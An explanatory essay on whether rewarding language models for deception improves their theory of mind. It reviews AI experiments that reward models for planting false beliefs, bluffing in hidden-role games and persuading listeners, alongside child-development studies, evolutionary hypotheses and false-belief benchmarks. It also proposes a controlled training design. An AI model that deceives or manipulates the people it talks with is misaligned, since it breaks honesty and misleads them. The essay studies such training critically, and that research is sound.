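# Whether deception training improves theory of mind in language models

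## What the claim says and what would test it

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, know, want or intend, and to use this to predict or influence them. Psychologists have studied it in children and apes since the late 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece.

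Some training rewards a language model for bluffing, hiding which side it is on in a game, or planting a false belief in whoever it is talking to. This may also teach the model to represent what others believe. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model rewarded only for fooling an attacker also got better at judging what the attacker knew. If that holds generally, developers who want a more perceptive assistant have a reason to train it to deceive, a surprising enough implication that the claim is worth testing.

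An old argument for the idea is that an agent must understand that others can hold false beliefs in order to induce one on purpose. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) uses this argument to connect deception with theory of mind. But the argument only concerns what intentional deception requires, so it leaves open whether practising deception is a good way to acquire theory of mind, and whether a model could earn the reward without it.

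### The false-belief task

The standard test of theory of mind is a short story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

A false-belief task is a question about what someone will think or do when their belief no longer matches the facts. For example, Sally puts her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A child who answers from their own knowledge says Sally will look in the box, but the right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. If Sally had watched Anne through the window, the same question would be a true-belief question, and the answer would be the box. The order of a belief is its depth of nesting. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), classifies "Where will Sally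 look for her marble?" as first order and "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" as second order.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the task in 1983. Their abstract, which appears in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable, an online catalogue of psychological traits, gives the pass rates for two such stories: none of the 3–4-year-olds, 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. The story then continued with a less well-known part, in which the character, who still believed that the object was in its old place, wanted either to deceive a rival about where it was or to inform a friend. Because the character's belief is false, the correct answer is that the lie will send the rival to the place where the object really is. When children had the character's belief right, they also got both the lie and the honest tip right 85% of the time.

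Passing the Sally-Anne test does not prove that a respondent represents beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a respondent can give the right answer about Sally by following the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them. This is one reason to want tests that require the respondent to influence another mind as well as make predictions about it.

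### Deception training

Deception training rewards a model for causing or maintaining a false belief in another agent. This definition is based on the outcome, which suits a training experiment because a reward has to depend on something a program can score. Philosophers disagree about whether deception also requires intent and whether silence can count. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) review the rival definitions in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, then propose measuring how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after hearing the speaker.

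Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a scoring rule or a judge assigns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The reward carries no information about why an output worked, so training reinforces a lie that succeeded because it fitted the listener's beliefs and also one that succeeded because the listener was gullible.

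Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example outputs written by people or another model. A model can learn the phrasing of skilled liars this way without learning the reasoning behind it. In self-play, copies of the same model play with or against each other, which provides any number of games without human players and makes the opponents stronger as the model improves. Researchers commonly combine this way of generating games with reinforcement learning.

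An older experiment with small game-playing agents, which used no language, shows how explicit a reward for deception can be. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a hidden-role game, a game in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side and must conceal it. One team tries to rescue a general while a lone opponent tries to find and shoot him. In one training condition the opponent received, on top of the points for winning, a bonus of −log ρ for its actions, where

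$$\rho=\frac{\text{probability of the action, given the player's true role}}{\text{probability of the action, averaged over the roles the player might have}}$$

with both probabilities as an observer would reckon them. An action with ρ above 1 gives the role away and costs points; an action with ρ below 1 misleads and earns them. It has to be the observer's reckoning. Firing in the general's direction looks damning to someone who knows that the shooter can see the general, and looks like nothing much to someone who has no idea he is there.

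### Three claims in one sentence

"Deception training improves theory of mind" can mean that practising deception makes a model better at modelling beliefs. It can also mean that practising deception improves this ability more than an equal amount of some other practice would. Or it can mean that a model cannot learn to model beliefs without practising deception.

These claims need different evidence. Comparing the model before and after deception training is a start for testing whether the training improves theory of mind. Testing whether it works better than other practice requires a matched control, which is a comparison model trained equally long on a task that differs only in the feature being tested. The claim that deception training is necessary is the easiest to refute, since a single model that learned to track beliefs from purely cooperative work would disprove it. It is also easy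 to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another. When a model's score rises after it practises lying, people may credit the lying, although the same model might have gained as much from a task that involved no lying.

### One scene, three ways

Ruth knows that a key is in the left of three drawers. Ben wants the key and has already opened one drawer and found it empty. Ruth did not see clearly which one he opened, but she thinks there is an 80% chance it was the right drawer and a 20% chance it was the middle one. She may say one sentence to Ben before he opens a drawer. Suppose for now that he believes whatever he hears unless he has seen otherwise, and that he chooses with equal probability between drawers he cannot tell apart.

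Ruth wants Ben to miss the key, which is in the left-hand drawer, so she tells him it is in the middle one. With probability 0.8, Ben has already opened the right-hand drawer, so he believes her and misses the key. With probability 0.2, he has opened the middle drawer instead, so he knows she is lying and guesses between left and right. His overall probability of missing is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. If she had named the right-hand drawer, it would have been 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.6, so naming the middle drawer is the better lie because it fits what Ben has probably seen.

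Now suppose Ruth is on Ben's side, in a game whose rules allow her to say only where the key is not. If she says "It's not in the middle drawer", Ben can work out where the key is, provided he has already ruled out the right-hand drawer. He learns nothing if the middle drawer is the one he opened. He finds the key with probability 0.9, compared with 0.6 if she says "It's not in the right-hand drawer". The arithmetic and the estimate of Ben's belief are the same as for the bluff. The restriction on what Ruth may say is important because if she could say "left", she could help Ben without considering what he knows, and a cooperative task of that sort would be a poor comparison for a deceptive one.

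When Ben tries to catch a bluff, what he should conclude depends on what Ruth thinks he knows, which is a second-order belief. Suppose he has opened the right-hand drawer and found it empty, so he thinks the key is equally likely to be in the left or the middle drawer. Ruth tells him "It's in the middle drawer", and he thinks she is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. An honest Ruth names the drawer with the key in it, and a deceptive Ruth names an empty one that she expects him to believe. If she watched him open the right-hand drawer, a deceptive Ruth would say "middle" whenever the key was on the left, just as an honest Ruth would whenever it was in the middle, so her statement leaves him at even odds. If she has no idea which drawer he opened, a deceptive Ruth with the key on the left would say "right" half the time. "Middle" is then twice as likely to come from an honest Ruth,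 and Ben should put the chance that the key is there at two in three.

Bluffing and hinting are both forms of social influence, changing what others believe or decide by what one says. Catching the bluff is social reading, inferring hidden roles, beliefs or intentions from what others say and do. For the speaker's side there is a compact formula:

$$u^{*}=\arg\max_{u}\sum_{b} q(b)\,V(b_u)$$

Here *b* is a belief Ben might hold, *q(b)* is the probability Ruth gives to his holding it, *b<sub>u</sub>* is that belief after Ben hears the sentence *u*, and *V* is the value she puts on the result. The speaker picks the sentence that maximizes the expected value of the listener's updated belief. *V* is the probability Ben then gives to the left drawer if the speaker is a helper, and one minus that probability if the speaker is a deceiver. The rest of the formula models the listener, and a helper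 and a deceiver can use exactly the same model.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, make the same separation in their model of persuasion. Their informative speaker scores a sentence by the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the true state of the world after hearing it. Their persuasive speaker replaces the true state with a goal state, which need not be true. A false statement also need not have a hostile aim. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, imagine Grace, who wants her friend Harold to find a Lebanese food truck that has moved to the south car park. She can tell him to look out of the south window. If Grace must keep the truck secret from a colleague, she can falsely announce free t-shirts in that car park, knowing that only Harold would want one. Both the lie and the honest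 instruction rely on the same understanding of how Harold's beliefs and desires produce his actions.

Training can also push *V* in either direction. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning with their measure of the listener's false beliefs to make a model less deceptive, and report a 77.6% reduction in deception compared with other instruction-tuned models.

### Why deception might teach more

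Even if the model of the listener is the same, the deceptive version can offer something extra, because the formula takes *q* as given and finding *q* is the hard part. A cooperative Ben will tell Ruth which drawer he opened if she asks, but an opponent has reason to keep quiet or lie, so a deceiver has to infer his beliefs from his behaviour. That requires a record of his behaviour. In *Readable Minds* (2026), an experiment with poker-playing language models, deception grounded in a model of the opponent appeared only when the players had memory.

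Opponents also expect lies, which changes how they respond to what they are told. Barnett and colleagues showed how much this can matter with a game about five hidden sticks. Two contestants each reveal one stick to a judge, one arguing that the average length is above five inches and the other that it is below. If the contestant arguing for "longer" reveals a six-inch stick, a suspicious judge assumes it is the longest available and concludes that the sticks are probably short. Of 723 participants, 485 expected a contestant to lead with the strongest evidence, and weak evidence moved them away from the contestant's claim, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where about 50 is neutral. The other 238 stayed near neutral, at 50.1. A persuader with only weak evidence therefore needs to know what the judge expects.

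Misjudging what a listener knows also has worse consequences when deceiving than when helping. When a helper misjudges what a friend knows, the friend asks again. In the task that Xiao and colleagues designed, a defender whose lie clashes with what the attacker already knows loses the attacker's trust and can lose the game. Reinforcement learning relies on penalties of this kind, so training on a task that penalises wrong beliefs about what the listener knows should produce more accurate ones.

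This is a reasonable argument, but it supports practice against guarded and suspicious opponents more than it supports lying, because an honest player whom nobody trusts faces much the same difficulties.

### Why it might teach nothing

A speaker can influence people without modelling them. Ho and colleagues distinguish planning, which uses a causal model to predict what an action will do, from habit, which repeats actions that have been rewarded before. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may come to use it more often without considering what he is thinking. They identify habit with model-free reinforcement learning, which learns the value of actions directly from reward. Language models are usually trained this way. A network may still develop a model of the listener, but the training does not require one. In the hidden-role experiment by Aitchison and colleagues,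 the component that predicted other players' beliefs was trained on its own targets. The researchers discarded it when training ended, and the finished agents still misled their opponents.

Moore and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a model can be good at influencing people without being good at modelling their beliefs. In their experiments, a persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. In one experiment the target was a program that chose only by how well each proposal matched its assigned values. When the persuader had to ask about those values and what the target already knew, OpenAI's o3 (2025) succeeded 6% of the time and humans 29%, against a chance benchmark of 10%. When the persuader could see both, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and humans 22%. When people played the target and the persuader again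 could not see their knowledge or values, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%.

That last pair of figures comes from only 43 and 44 games, too few to say with confidence that o3 was the better persuader. But o3 did persuade listeners far more often than chance, though it had apparently done little to find out what they were thinking. The researchers acknowledge that o3's failure against the program could reflect weak multi-step planning or the program's stilted conversation, and a newer model might well do better. Deception training would still have a problem, because if rhetoric persuades human listeners, rewarding a model for persuading them will strengthen its rhetoric, whether or not it gets better at modelling their beliefs.

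### The ideal experiment

A good test would start from four copies of one language model and train each for equally long, with the same algorithm, on one of four tasks. In terms of the drawers:

| Task | What earns the reward | What a comparison with the deceptive role isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive role | Ruth gets a suspicious Ben to open a wrong drawer | |
| Honest role in the same game | Ruth gets an equally suspicious Ben to open the right drawer | The effect of misleading someone, with the game held constant |
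| Cooperative task | Ruth helps a trusting Ben, but may say only where the key is not | The effect of conflict and suspicion |
| Non-social task | The model finds the key from a log of where it has been | The effect of dealing with another mind at all |

The honest role is the most important control because it changes *V* and almost nothing else. The non-social task tests whether the model has simply become better at careful reasoning, which *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) makes plausible. Developmental psychologists faced the same problem decades ago, and The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes Debbie Zaitchik's solution, the "false photograph" story of 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where it will be in the picture. This requires the same reasoning as a false-belief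 task, but about an outdated photograph instead of an outdated belief.

Some practical details could spoil the comparison. The tasks should be about equally hard for the untrained model, because reinforcement learning gets very little signal from a task the model always wins or always loses. Ben should be a fixed opponent, because in ordinary self-play the same model learns from both roles, and we couldn't tell what each role had taught it. He should also be hard to sway with rhetoric, for the reason shown by o3's success with human listeners. Each training run needs repeating several times, because identical runs can end with different scores.

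Afterwards, all four copies and the untrained original would take tests that none of them had trained on. The tests should measure transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that differ from those used in training. Transfer may not occur. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that failure for reinforcement learning. The tests should cover both inferring what others think and influencing them. They should include newly written false-belief stories, each paired with a true-belief version, predictions of what a stranger will do next, and persuasion of a target whose knowledge the model has to discover by asking. Using only bluffing games would favour the deceptive copy.

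If the deceptive copy outscores both the original and the non-social copy, practising deception has improved belief modelling. If it also outscores the honest and cooperative copies, deception practice has worked better than those alternatives. If the cooperative copy clearly outscores the non-social one, that would refute the claim that deception is necessary. If the deceptive and honest copies tie and both outscore the cooperative one, the advantage would come from playing against a suspicious opponent, and a developer could get the same benefit without rewarding lies.

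## Evidence from children, evolution and simulated societies

Psychologists were testing the link between lying and theory of mind in preschool children long before anyone tested it in language models. Some taught children about beliefs and then tested whether they would lie, while one team taught children to lie and then tested their theory of mind. Evolutionary theorists disagree about whether rivalry or cooperation made humans good at inferring what others think and feel, and a few researchers have built simulated societies to explore this question.

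### Children who understand beliefs start to lie

Most of the experiments with children use a version of the same game. A child hides a sticker or a sweet under one of two cups while an adult's eyes are closed. The adult then asks where the prize is and always picks the cup the child points to. The adult keeps any prize they find, so the child can win only by pointing to the empty cup. Many three-year-olds keep pointing to the full cup and lose the prize every round.

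Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, studied 42 three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. One group learned about mental states and the other about physical concepts. The first group began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. The second group was significantly less inclined to lie. Nobody had taught either group to deceive, so the first group had applied what they learned about minds to a game about stickers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers also argue that the children had not just memorised what they were taught.

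Polite lies follow the same pattern in older children. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (2024) describes an experiment with 66 nine- and ten-year-olds, none of whom had told a polite lie when they received a disappointing present. After four sessions of conversation-based training, the 32 children in the trained group were more likely to tell one than the 34 in an active control group. The effect had faded six months later.

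*Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (Ding, Heyman and colleagues, 2018) looks more like deception training. Children averaging 34.7 months old played ten rounds of the hiding game a day, and nobody told them how to win. Most discovered deception by themselves and used it systematically by the tenth day, though some took much longer than others. According to Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better*, the slowest group lied in only 41% of rounds at the end, while the fastest learners had scored higher on theory of mind and on executive function, which includes self-control and working memory.

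Gail Heyman, one of the researchers, writes that they wanted to know whether certain social experiences might lead children to learn to deceive earlier than usual. The experience evidently did. But the link with theory of mind is only a correlation, in which children who already had better theory of mind learned faster. General quickness could explain this, since a child who is quick at most things would also learn the game quickly and do well on the tests.

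### Teaching children to deceive

One experiment did train children to deceive and then measure their theory of mind. Ding, Heyman, Sai and colleagues published it in 2018 as *Learning to deceive has cognitive benefits* (abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News, *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*). The researchers recruited 42 children, 40 months old on average, who showed no initial ability to deceive, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups played a hiding game against an adult on four consecutive days. The child hid a treat such as popcorn in one hand, and the adult chose whichever hand the child indicated (University of Toronto, *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits*). Only one group learned how to deceive the adult. Those children improved significantly in theory of mind and executive function, unlike the control group.

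This is direct evidence that deception training can improve theory of mind, and the control is fairly good because both groups spent the same time on the same game. But the groups differed in more than lying, since the taught children were told how to win and then won treats, while the others presumably kept losing. Hearing an adult explain how to send someone to the wrong hand might itself teach children about beliefs. The experiment also can't show that deception teaches more than cooperation does, because it had no third group that learned an equally demanding way of helping a partner.

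It also does not show how long the benefit lasts. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024) point out in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* that the children took the final tests the day after training ended. They suggest that the gain in false-belief understanding might be a short-term spike after several days of practice in taking another person's perspective.

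One study followed 104 children, with an average age of four and a half, who played a hiding game and answered false-belief questions three times at four-month intervals. The researchers tested whether lying and false-belief understanding each predicted the other at the next session, after controlling for the child's earlier scores, age, verbal ability and self-control. False-belief understanding predicted later lying, with standardised coefficients of 0.24 and 0.26, but lying did not significantly predict later false-belief understanding.

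The evidence for that asymmetry is weaker than it sounds. By the second session, the children averaged 1.79 out of 2 on the story about a moved object, which left little room for lying to improve their scores. The raw correlations also differ less than the asymmetry implies. Between the second and third sessions, earlier false-belief understanding correlated with later lying at 0.27, and earlier lying correlated with later false-belief understanding at 0.18.

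*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) provides a better test because its 97 children were younger and had more to learn. The share who passed the false-belief question rose from 10% to 30% to 51% over eight months. Lying still did not predict that progress, but it did predict slower progress in understanding how someone with a mistaken belief will feel. False-belief understanding did not predict lying either. The best predictor of lying was the simpler understanding that other people can want different things.

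The two studies reached different conclusions about whether false-belief understanding leads to lying, but both found that lying does not noticeably lead to false-belief understanding. Neither refutes the four-day experiment, because the number of lies a child tells in ten rounds of a game measures how readily the child lies that day and is a poor measure of how much practice the child has had.

### Winning without understanding beliefs

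At the first session of the study by Zhao and colleagues, only 10% of the children passed the false-belief question, yet the average child lied in 4.55 of ten rounds. Even if every child who passed had lied in all ten rounds, they would account for only about one of those 4.55 lies per child. More than three quarters of the lies must therefore have come from children who failed the question.

Some of these children may have understood more than a single test question could detect. But the adult always believes the child, so pointing to the empty cup wins every round, and a child can learn this from the stickers alone. In Ho and colleagues' terms, that would be habit rather than planning. Simple deceit also appears before the first birthday in some babies, according to the University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception*.

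As expected, lying and theory of mind are only weakly related in general. Wang and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies and put the correlation at 0.17 and 0.23. Even at the higher figure, differences in one account for only about 5% of the differences in the other. Theory of mind is much more strongly linked to keeping a lie going than to telling it. In one common test, the experimenter asks a child to guess what a hidden toy is, then leaves the room. Children who peek and deny it must then explain their guess without giving themselves away, so they have to keep track of what the experimenter knows and what would sound plausible to someone who hadn't seen them peek.

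### Learning about beliefs without lying

Children can also improve at false-belief tasks without practising deception. In 2003, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg trained 60 preschoolers who had failed false-belief tests. One group practised false-belief tasks with feedback. Another practised sentences that report someone's idea in a complement clause, as in "She thinks it's her book". Both groups improved at false-belief tasks, but a control group did not. The control group practised relative clauses, which also put one clause inside another but do not attribute ideas to anyone.

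Later researchers found problems with this experiment. In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues note that the training contained only two genuine complement clauses, because most of the sentences quoted speech directly. The final tests also used complement clauses, so the children might have become better at understanding the question without understanding beliefs any better.

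Their own experiment with 76 three-year-olds avoided that problem. All the children did the same activities over several weeks, including one with a bar of soap shaped like a banana. A puppet mistook each object for what it looked like, then discovered what it was. The groups differed only in the sentences they heard: 25 children heard simple clauses, 25 heard clauses beginning "I think" or "I know", and 26 heard "he thinks" or "he knows". The "I" group improved more on false-belief questions than the simple-clause group. The "he" group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

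These gains were small, with the average score across all three groups rising from 1.97 to 2.29 out of five. The advantage of the "I" sentences appeared mainly in children who started with a weak grasp of complement clauses. Based on the published coefficients, there is little or no advantage for a child with average skill.

Being fooled doesn't seem to teach children much about false beliefs by itself. In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) showed three-year-olds deceptive objects, which look like one thing and turn out to be another. Children's false belief understanding did not improve when they saw the objects without accompanying language, but it did when an adult talked them through the change of perspective. It also improved when they practised complement clauses without any deceptive objects.

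Teaching children closely related concepts can help too. Slaughter and Gopnik, in *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind* (1996), trained three-year-olds for two weeks either on belief or on desire and perception. Both groups beat a control group that had practised number conservation, the idea that spreading out a row of objects doesn't change how many there are. In a meta-analysis of 45 experiments with 1,529 children, the average benefit of theory-of-mind training over control procedures was 0.75 standard deviations, which means a typical trained child would outscore about 77% of untrained children.

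These results rule out the claim that children need practice in deceiving to learn about false beliefs. They don't show whether such practice works better than the alternatives, since nobody compared the methods on the same children with the same tests. *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* (Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues, 2021) reports a related comparison, of performance rather than learning. Four-year-olds tried to plant a false belief in someone's mind, either to be the only winner of some stickers or to win them jointly with another player. The children did better when the goal was cooperative. Both versions required deception, so the difference came from who stood to benefit from it.

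### Rivalry and cooperation in evolution

The belief that deception is especially good for the mind owes a lot to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten set out in the 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They argued that the hardest problems in a monkey's or ape's life come from its companions. An animal that lives in a permanent group needs the others for protection but competes with them for food and mates. It does best if it can use them to its advantage without breaking up the group, so natural selection favours skill in social manipulation.

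Deception was their most striking evidence. In one well-known case, a young baboon came upon an adult female who had just dug up a root, and he screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother, who outranked the female, chased her away, and he ate the root. In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), Byrne and Nadia Corp later found that observers record more deception in species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which plays a large part in complex behaviour.

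Byrne and Whiten did not treat every such trick as a sign of theory of mind. The young baboon might once have screamed in real fear, got food as a result, and then repeated what worked, much as a child can learn to point to the empty cup. They also used "Machiavellian" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, to include alliances and helpfulness that ultimately serve the individual's interests.

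Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello proposed an alternative in *Cooperation and human cognition* (2007). They accept that competition drove much of the evolution of primate intelligence, but argue that cooperation made human thinking distinctive. They call this the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that children acquire higher mental abilities through interaction with others. In their account, humans evolved the motivation and skill to share goals. Two people working towards a shared goal attend to the same things and know it. This gives them a common object on which they can have different perspectives, and a child who has taken part in many such exchanges can come to understand what a perspective is.

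Experiments with chimpanzees are part of the case that competition alone does not produce human social understanding. A low-ranking chimpanzee competing for food takes account of what a dominant rival can see. But chimpanzees do poorly when a human helpfully points to hidden food, a gesture that human infants understand soon after their first birthday. Chimpanzees compete a lot, so if competition were enough, they should have more of the social understanding that humans have.

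The two hypotheses overlap more than their names suggest, and they differ mainly in what they try to explain. Byrne and Whiten asked why primates are clever at all, whereas Moll and Tomasello ask why humans differ from other apes. Neither hypothesis establishes how an individual learns best. Theory of mind could have evolved because it helped our ancestors outwit rivals, even if children today acquire it mostly through conversation.

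### An arms race between simulated minds

Ştefan Sarkadi took up the competitive idea in a 2023 simulation, *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, in which agents can have different levels of theory of mind. Sarkadi concludes that deception drives the emergence of the higher levels. In such an arms race, a deceiver gains by thinking one step further than the victim, the victim gains by catching up, and the cycle repeats.

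How much we can learn about deception from a result like this depends on what the modeller assumes. For example, suppose two players use the children's two cups. One hides a prize and points to a cup, the other opens a cup, and whoever ends up with the prize scores 1.

| Steps of reasoning | Player | Expects | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hider | Nothing in particular | Points to the full cup |
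| 0 | Seeker | Nothing in particular | Opens the cup the hider points to |
| 1 | Hider | A trusting seeker | Points to the empty cup |
| 2 | Seeker | A lying hider | Opens the other cup |
| 3 | Hider | A seeker who reverses | Points to the full cup |

If all seekers are trusting, a lying hider scores 1 in each round and an honest one scores 0, so lying spreads. Seekers then do better by opening the other cup, and once most of them do so, the three-step hider wins by telling the truth. But the simple honest hider at the top of the table makes the same move. If each step of reasoning lowers the score by 0.1, because thinking takes time and energy, the three-step hider scores 0.7 and the simple one scores 1. Selection then favours the simple hider, so strategies cycle and reasoning doesn't get deeper. A hider could also point at random, which wins half the time against any seeker and requires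 no theory of mind.

Deeper reasoning is worthwhile when it achieves something no fixed rule can. Suppose half the seekers trust the hider and half do the opposite of what she says. A hider who always lies or always tells the truth scores 0.5 on average. A hider who works out from earlier rounds which kind of seeker she is facing can win every time, and scores 0.7 after the deduction for three steps of reasoning.

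A modeller can therefore produce an arms race by attaching only a small penalty to each extra level of theory of mind and letting each level detect deception by the level below. Such a simulation shows that deception *can* be enough for higher levels to evolve. Testing whether deception in particular matters would require keeping the same agents and penalties but replacing deception with another task that requires anticipating others.

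### Models with other motives

Marie Devaine, Guillaume Hollard and Jean Daunizeau compared two games in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?* (2014). Their agents learn about each other as they play, and differ in how many layers of "I think that you think" they can handle. In the competitive game, hide-and-seek, one player tries to choose the same place as the other, who tries to choose a different one. In the cooperative game, both players want to end up in the same place, but each prefers a different one.

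Their main result is that evolution can favour limited theory of mind even when deeper reasoning uses no extra biological resources. A sophisticated agent must infer more about its opponent from the same few moves, so it cannot fully exploit simpler agents. Cooperation favoured lower levels of theory of mind than competition did. A plausible reason is that two partners who keep anticipating each other can fail to coordinate, whereas a predictable partner is easier to coordinate with.

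This model therefore partly supports the competitive side, although it is sometimes grouped with the cooperative alternatives. This support is not specific to deception, because the players in the hide-and-seek game make no statements and so never lie. They need to predict their opponent while staying hard to predict themselves.

Mixed motives can also reward deeper reasoning without any lying. In *Negotiating with other minds* (2017), by Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij, simulated agents traded coloured chips that each needed to reach a goal on a board, and neither knew the other's goal. First-order theory of mind helped only to a limited extent, but second-order theory of mind helped a great deal, because an agent that considered how its partner would interpret an offer could use the offer to communicate what it needed.

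Luke McNally and Andrew Jackson argue in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (2013) that cooperation may even be what makes deception worthwhile. When individuals help only those who seem cooperative, an open cheat gets no help, but a disguised one gets help while giving little in return. Cooperators in such a society also have to judge other people well, so it would be hard to tell whether deception or cooperation had improved anyone's theory of mind.

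### From children to language models

Language is probably the biggest difference between a three-year-old and a language model. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* sets out three explanations of why complement clauses are associated with false-belief understanding. The clauses may be a sign of good general language, they may occur in conversations rich in information about minds, or they may help a child hold several perspectives in mind at once. A language model has read an enormous number of sentences with these clauses and conversations of this kind, so whichever explanation is right, it has already received most of what the language training gave those children. The results from Boeg Thomsen and colleagues suggest that more such training would help it little, since the benefit faded as children's grasp of the sentences improved.

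The results of the four-day deception experiment carry over to language models less well than its design would suggest. The children could not deceive at all when it began, and they were at an age when theory of mind develops fast. A language model starts with plenty of knowledge about both lying and beliefs. If its score on a belief test rises after deception training, it may have learned to apply knowledge it already had. Researchers could test this by instructing the model, before any deception training, to work out what each person knows before it answers, and measuring how much of the gain appears.

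Self-control is another complication, because children have to suppress the urge to tell the truth when they lie. The children taught to deceive improved in executive function as well as theory of mind. A chatbot may also do badly at deception because its developers trained it to be honest, rather than because it models beliefs poorly. Rewarding it for lying could undo that training and make it a far more successful liar without changing how well it represents the listener.

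The evolutionary arguments apply only partly to language models. Selection acts on a population over many generations, and each animal must spend energy to maintain its brain, whereas training adjusts a single network whose size is fixed in advance.

The hiding game closely resembles reinforcement learning because it has many rounds, a prize for a successful lie and no explanation of why the lie worked. Its weakness is that the adult believes everything. A better version for a child or a model would use several opponents, some trusting and some inclined to pick the cup the player didn't point to, and would swap them without warning. No single way of pointing would keep winning, so the player would have to infer what each opponent expected from that opponent's choices.

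## False-belief benchmarks and what a higher score shows

Researchers who claim that training improved a model's theory of mind usually cite a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Most of these benchmarks are based on the Sally-Anne story. A model can score higher because it tracks beliefs better, but also because it guesses differently or has become used to a type of story. A higher score is good evidence of improved theory of mind only if the benchmark can distinguish between these explanations.

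### How the main tests work

The boots and the dog below are real test items, and the flask and the milk are illustrations in the same style.

ToMi, from 2019, uses a program to generate versions of the Sally-Anne story by filling templates with names, rooms and objects. In a sample item from *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023), Jackson and Chloe enter a hall, and there are boots in a bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The questions cover where the boots were first and are now, where Chloe will look (the pantry) and where she thinks Jackson will look (the bathtub). According to *TimeToM* (2024), the template lets a character either leave before the move or stay and watch it, so the same wording can produce a false-belief or a true-belief question. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

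Mass-producing test stories can introduce errors. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that some ToMi stories leave it unclear which room a container is in, so a sensible reader can disagree with the answer key. The paper's revised version of ToMi adds sentences that make the location clear and corrects wrong answers to some second-order questions.

BigToM moved the test into everyday life. As *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) explains, its creators wrote abstract causal templates, and a language model turned them into stories. Suppose Priya fills a flask with tea for a guest who can't drink coffee, and a colleague swaps the tea for coffee while she is out. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) lists three types of question:

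- Forward belief: what does Priya think is in the flask?
- Forward action: will she serve it to the guest or make fresh tea?
- Backward belief: she serves it to the guest, so what does she think is in it?

Hi-ToM goes beyond second-order beliefs, with questions like "Where does Priya think Omar thinks Lena thinks the flask is?" In their review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that accuracy fell as the order of belief rose. OpenToM has longer stories about characters with personalities and preferences, and includes questions about feelings. For example, Omar might hide the flask because he hates the smell of coffee, and the question would be how Priya would feel about it if she saw him.

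*FANToM* (2023) replaces the story with a conversation that people leave and rejoin. One example question is "What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?" The model chooses between the answer someone who heard everything would give and the answer that fits what Kailey could know. It must also list everyone who knows the breed, and answer a separate yes-or-no question about whether each person knows it. A model that keeps track of who heard what should get all of these right.

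SimpleToM tests whether a model uses a belief it has correctly identified. Suppose a carton of milk has gone sour, and Omar takes it from the shelf and walks to the till. The explicit question is whether he knows the milk is sour. The applied questions are what he will do next and whether this is reasonable. In *SimpleToM* (2024), leading models of the time answered the explicit questions much better than the applied ones.

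*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with white lies, which bear more directly on deception. In one example, someone turns down an invitation by inventing a dinner reservation. The questions cover who knows the truth, why the person lied, and who could have told the lie or seen through it. All nine models did substantially worse than humans. The models could keep track of what each character knew, but often could not use it to explain the lie.

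### From a bag of popcorn to adversarial stories

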